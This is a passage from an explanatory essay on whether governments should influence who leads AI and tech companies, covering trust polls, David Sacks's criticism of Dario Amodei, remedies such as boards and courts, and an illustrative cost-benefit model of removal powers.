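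A competent and honest leader may still care too much about profit or fame. Dismissing that leader does little to fix this if the successor has the same investors and the same kind of pay. Laws that make a developer pay for the harm it causes would make harmful conduct less profitable, and directors with no shares in the company would have less reason to put profit first.

Someone may think well of Mark Zuckerberg and still object to one person controlling most of the votes at Meta. Replacing him would not help if his successor had the same votes. The remedy is to divide the power, for example by limiting how many votes a founder's shares can carry. Government coercion would only transfer unchecked power from the founder to an official.

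### What surveys have found

Morning Consult, a polling company, asked 1,048 US adults on 6 May 2026 whether they agreed with various statements about American AI companies. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, gives the results, which touch on all four kinds of distrust:

| Statement about AI companies | Agreed |
|---|---|
| They respond quickly when their products cause harm | 13% |
| They are upfront about their products' limitations and potential risks | 13% |
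| They dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks | 33% |
| They prioritise profit over the public good | 31% |
| They have too much influence | 30% |
| They are run by people who are not trustworthy | 28% |
| Their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy | 12% |

Only 12% called the leaders trustworthy, but just 28% called them untrustworthy, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement. Many people probably know too little about the leaders to judge them.

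A January poll of about 1,800 people supports this reading. Morning Consult conducted it for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies. Of those polled, 26% had a favourable overall opinion of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, about 30% had an unfavourable one, and 44% had none. Mark Zuckerberg is better known and has a lower net rating, with 34% favourable and 49% unfavourable. *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (Sakla, 2025) reports an earlier Pew Research Center survey in which two-thirds of adults viewed Zuckerberg unfavourably and 54% viewed Musk unfavourably. Favourability questions do not separate doubts about a leader's honesty from dislike of his politics.

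In November 2026, Pew asked more precisely how much confidence people had in various groups to act in the public's best interests. Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, reports that 33% had confidence in technology company leaders. According to the local news report *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), 4% of the 1,754 adults who answered had a great deal of confidence, 29% a fair amount, 45% little and 22% none, with a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. By comparison, 32% had confidence in elected officials, 38% in business leaders in general and about 75% in the military. Pew conducted the survey from 16 to 23 November, the week in which Nvidia's board first refused to take Huang back and then reinstated him, so the news may have affected the answers. The question covered all technology companies, not just AI developers.

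These figures show that distrust of both sides is common. If 67% of adults have little or no confidence in technology leaders and about 68% lack confidence in elected officials, at least 35% must lack confidence in both. When Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, the federal government did worse than AI companies. Net trust, the share who said yes minus the share who said no, was −28 for the government and −14 for the companies. But that question was about using AI, and someone who doubts that federal agencies use it well may still want them to regulate it.

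Most Americans want the government involved in managing AI. In a September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, people tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves, and wanted companies and government to share the task (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). In an Associated Press-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Yet 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Many people therefore want the government to control AI but think badly of the official in charge.

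None of these questions was about whether the government should choose or remove a company's leaders, so the answers can't show how many people oppose coercion. American opinion may also be unusual. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asia have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

### David Sacks's call for Amodei to step aside

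On 13 September 2026, the day after calling for slower AI development, Dario Amodei repeated the call on television. He said the technology's rapid progress was a "warning sign", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replied in an interview with the same network the next day. He said it made no sense for Amodei to run an AI company if he believed AI would end humanity. Asianet Newsable quotes Sacks as saying that Amodei should explain how Anthropic could make advanced AI safe, or "step aside and let someone else lead it".

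Sacks was then co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and had left his post as the White House's AI and cryptocurrency "czar". CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* dates his departure to May, although Reuters reported on 26 March that he was stepping down. The council only makes recommendations, so Sacks could not cancel Anthropic's contracts himself. He probably still had some influence, since Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described an official at the National Economic Council as carrying on his work. But he made his demand in public and attached no penalty to it, so he was criticising Amodei rather than coercing him.

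The demand is partly reasonable, because a chief executive who says his industry is dangerous should be able to explain why his own company's work is justified. But Amodei can answer that a worried leader may take more precautions than a confident one, and that a successor would face the same technology and competition.

Sacks's doubts about Amodei's motives go back further. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account of Sacks, quotes him saying in May 2025 that Amodei turned legitimate concerns into sensational headlines and had an "agenda". In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to seek regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour it over competitors. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for a body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for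 driving licences, and said the delays would let China win.

Doubting Amodei's motives and doubting his ability lead to different conclusions. If he exaggerates the danger to win favourable rules, legislators should discount what he says, but Anthropic's models would be no safer under someone else. If he is sincere but cannot control the models, changing the leader might help, and an independent test would be the best way to find out whether he can control them. Sacks rejects mandatory testing before release, which leaves Anthropic's board to rely heavily on Amodei's explanation. Sacks's worry about delay is a reason to limit how long a test can hold up a release, but it is a much weaker objection to outside evaluators who have no power to block one.

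Sacks may have had motives of his own. CBS News lists SpaceX and Facebook among his past investments. SpaceX now owns xAI and Facebook has become Meta, so both companies compete with Anthropic. A director who received the same advice in private should want to know about any shares he still held, although his motives would not refute his argument.

### Four combinations of views

Trusting or distrusting a leader can go with either accepting or opposing officials' influence over who holds the post, which gives four combinations:

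| | Accepts officials' influence over the post | Opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Distrusts the leader** | Trump on Intel's Lip-Bu Tan, 7 August 2025 | Elizabeth Warren on Nvidia's Jensen Huang, December 2026 |
| **Trusts the leader** | Trump on Huang, November 2026 | Anthropic on Dario Amodei, 2026 |

Trump claimed the same kind of influence over a leader he distrusted and one he admired. He changed his mind about Tan within days, and about the best person to run Nvidia within two weeks. Anyone who accepts a president's influence because they agree with him about one chief executive has to expect his opinion of the next one to change as quickly.

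Warren called Huang a liar and described his return, after Trump's intervention, as part of a corruption scandal. But Trump was helping Huang, so she did not have to choose between removing an executive she distrusted and limiting the president's influence. She would face that choice if a president pressed Nvidia's board to dismiss him.

Anthropic's place in the table is the least informative, because a company has obvious reasons to defend its chief executive, in this case Dario Amodei. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's attempt to change the company's decisions, but the Pentagon had not asked for a new leader. The company also does not oppose state power in general, since Amodei wants federal oversight of AI.

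Sacks's position is close to Warren's. He distrusts Amodei and told CBS News that AI companies should not need government intervention to protect the public. But he objects to regulation, and someone can oppose a testing agency while approving of threats against a particular company. Sacks was still working in the White House when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February.

The Cato Institute does not fit into the table because it argues that Trump "crossed the line" by pressing for Huang's return but takes no view on whether Huang deserved the job. It also accepts that Nvidia's directors had good reason to ask officials what they knew about the suspected intelligence operation. People can therefore decide what officials may do to a company without first judging its leader.

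### Powers in an opponent's hands

One test of whether someone opposes coercion on principle is whether they accept only powers they would also accept in an opponent's hands. James Madison gave a reason for this in 1787, when he warned in *Federalist No. 10* that enlightened statesmen would not always be in charge. A Democrat who wants the next president to force Jensen Huang out of Nvidia can apply this test by imagining Trump using the same methods against a chief executive she admires.

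People need such a test because their trust in government changes with the party in power. AP-NORC (2026) asked whether people trusted information from federal agencies at least a moderate amount. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share who did rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. The question was about information, not power over companies. Agencies may also have become more or less reliable in those two years, but that alone can't easily explain why the two parties moved so far in opposite directions.

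Taken literally, the test is too strict. Few people would like an opponent to command the army or direct criminal prosecutions, but almost nobody would abolish either power. A more sensible test is how much damage an opponent could do within the power's limits, and whether giving up the power would be worse. A fitness test that removes leaders for proven deception passes fairly easily, because a hostile official would still have to prove the deception to a judge. A president's private call to a board fails, because the only limit on it is the president's own restraint.

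If a Democratic president refused to call company boards about their chief executives, the next Republican president could still do so. Congress could restrain both parties by requiring officials of every administration to disclose such contacts. A disclosure law would protect companies better than a custom that only one party follows.

The test applies to company founders too, and anyone who applies it only to governments will underestimate the danger from private power. Someone who admires Amodei might be happy for Anthropic's co-founders to cast 50.1% of the general vote. But if they would not accept the same arrangement with co-founders they distrusted, they have a reason to want stronger trustees or a fitness test, even under a leader they trust.

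### Other ways to remove a bad leader

The most serious objection to this position is the practical risk that opposing coercion will keep a dangerous person in charge of a powerful technology. A principle about presidential power will be little comfort to the people the technology harms. The answer to this objection depends on whether anyone besides the government can remove the leader.

A board can act fastest. Nvidia's directors accepted Huang's resignation three days after announcing their investigation. But pressure from officials (as at Nvidia) or from staff and investors (as at OpenAI) can undo a board's decision.

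Shareholders can act if the board does not. Huang owns far less than half of Nvidia, so the other shareholders could elect a board that would dismiss him. Zuckerberg controls the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders' main choices there are to go to court or sell their shares.

Courts and prosecutors can act against even a founder who controls the votes. Elizabeth Holmes held most of the votes at Theranos, the blood-testing company she founded. After the Securities and Exchange Commission accused her of fraud, she agreed in March 2018 to give up control and accepted a ten-year ban from leading any public company. She resigned as chief executive in June, when federal prosecutors charged her. Their prosecution, which led to a fraud conviction by a jury in January 2022, was not coercion in the sense used here.

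But journalists exposed problems with Theranos's tests in October 2015, well over two years before Holmes gave up control. A dangerous AI model could do great harm in that time. Federal prosecutors may also spare a leader the president favours, though state attorneys general could still bring a case.

These routes do not cover every case. A founder might control the votes, tell the truth and break no law, yet take risks that most experts consider reckless. Her board can't remove her, and no prosecutor has a case. Someone who opposes coercion has to accept that she will stay, at least until the law changes. Legislators can still forbid the reckless conduct at every developer, but if they don't, leaving her in charge may harm people.

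### An invented example

A simple calculation can show when a power to remove leaders is worth having. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose p is the chance that a leader is unfit, d is the chance that the state removes an unfit leader, and f is the chance that it removes a fit one. Removing an unfit leader brings a gain of G, and removing a fit one causes a loss of L. K is the cost of leaders trying to please officials, which companies bear even when officials remove nobody. The power is worth having if

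p·d·G > (1 − p)·f·L + K

The left side is the expected gain from removing unfit leaders. The right side is the expected loss from removing fit ones, plus the harm from leaders trying to please officials. Suppose one leader in five is unfit, so p = 0.2, and G and L are both 100. Officials with discretionary power don't have to prove anything, so they remove more unfit leaders but also more fit ones.

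| | Discretionary power | Rule-bound power |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of removing an unfit leader (d) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chance of removing a fit leader (f) | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Cost of leaders pleasing officials (K) | 5 | 2 |
| Expected gain | 10 | 8 |
| Expected cost | 13 | 3.6 |
| Break-even value of p | 0.25 | about 0.095 |

Discretionary power has an expected benefit of 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10. Its expected harm is 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8, plus 5 from pleasing officials, for a total of 13, so it does more harm than good. Rule-bound power has an expected benefit of 8 and an expected harm of 3.6, so it is worth having.

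The break-even value of p, the share of leaders who are unfit, is (fL + K) / (dG + fL). Discretionary power is worth having only if more than a quarter of leaders are unfit, while the threshold for rule-bound power is below one in ten. If more than about 61% of leaders were unfit, discretionary power would be better than rule-bound power.

The calculation also shows why distrust of one leader is a poor guide to what power officials should have. If someone is 90% sure that a particular chief executive is unfit, discretionary power over that leader has a net value of 39, compared with 33.8 for rule-bound power. But officials would have discretionary power over every leader, and if only one in five is unfit, each use produces an average net loss of 3.

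### What the calculation leaves out

Whether discretionary power is worth having depends heavily on the stakes. The example values removing an unfit leader at 100. If that value were above 130, discretionary power would be worth having, and above 470 it would be better than rule-bound power. Someone who thinks a reckless chief executive could cause a catastrophe may well set G that high. But officials could also cause a catastrophe by removing a careful leader who refuses a dangerous order, so L may be just as high. If G and L are equal, rule-bound power does better in this example, however large they are.

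The formula also leaves out what would happen without the state. If boards would dismiss half of the unfit leaders anyway, the state's removals would bring only half the gain. Discretionary power would then bring a gain of 5 and a loss of 13, and rule-bound power a gain of 4 and a loss of 3.6, so even rule-bound power would barely be worth having. The gain would shrink further if the successors were no better than the leaders they replaced.

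People also disagree about what "unfit" means. Sacks might call a chief executive unfit for frightening the public, while someone else might call the same person unusually responsible, so they would choose different values of p for the same group of leaders. An official who counts criticism of the president as unfitness would remove good leaders and record each removal as a success. The average removal rate for fit leaders can hide this bias. If a sixth of fit leaders criticise the president and face a 50% chance of removal, while the others face a 2% chance, the average is still 10%. The calculation would treat these removals the same as random mistakes, although they would silence many of the critics.

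In this calculation the state can only remove leaders, but a real government can also protect them. Suppose officials use discretionary power to keep a tenth of all unfit leaders in their jobs when their boards would have dismissed them. That adds 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2 to the harm from the power, raising it to 15, against a gain of 10. If Huang is unfit, his reinstatement was an example of this. A court that can only remove leaders could not have reinstated him, and if it had found no grounds to remove him, Nvidia's board could still have dismissed him.
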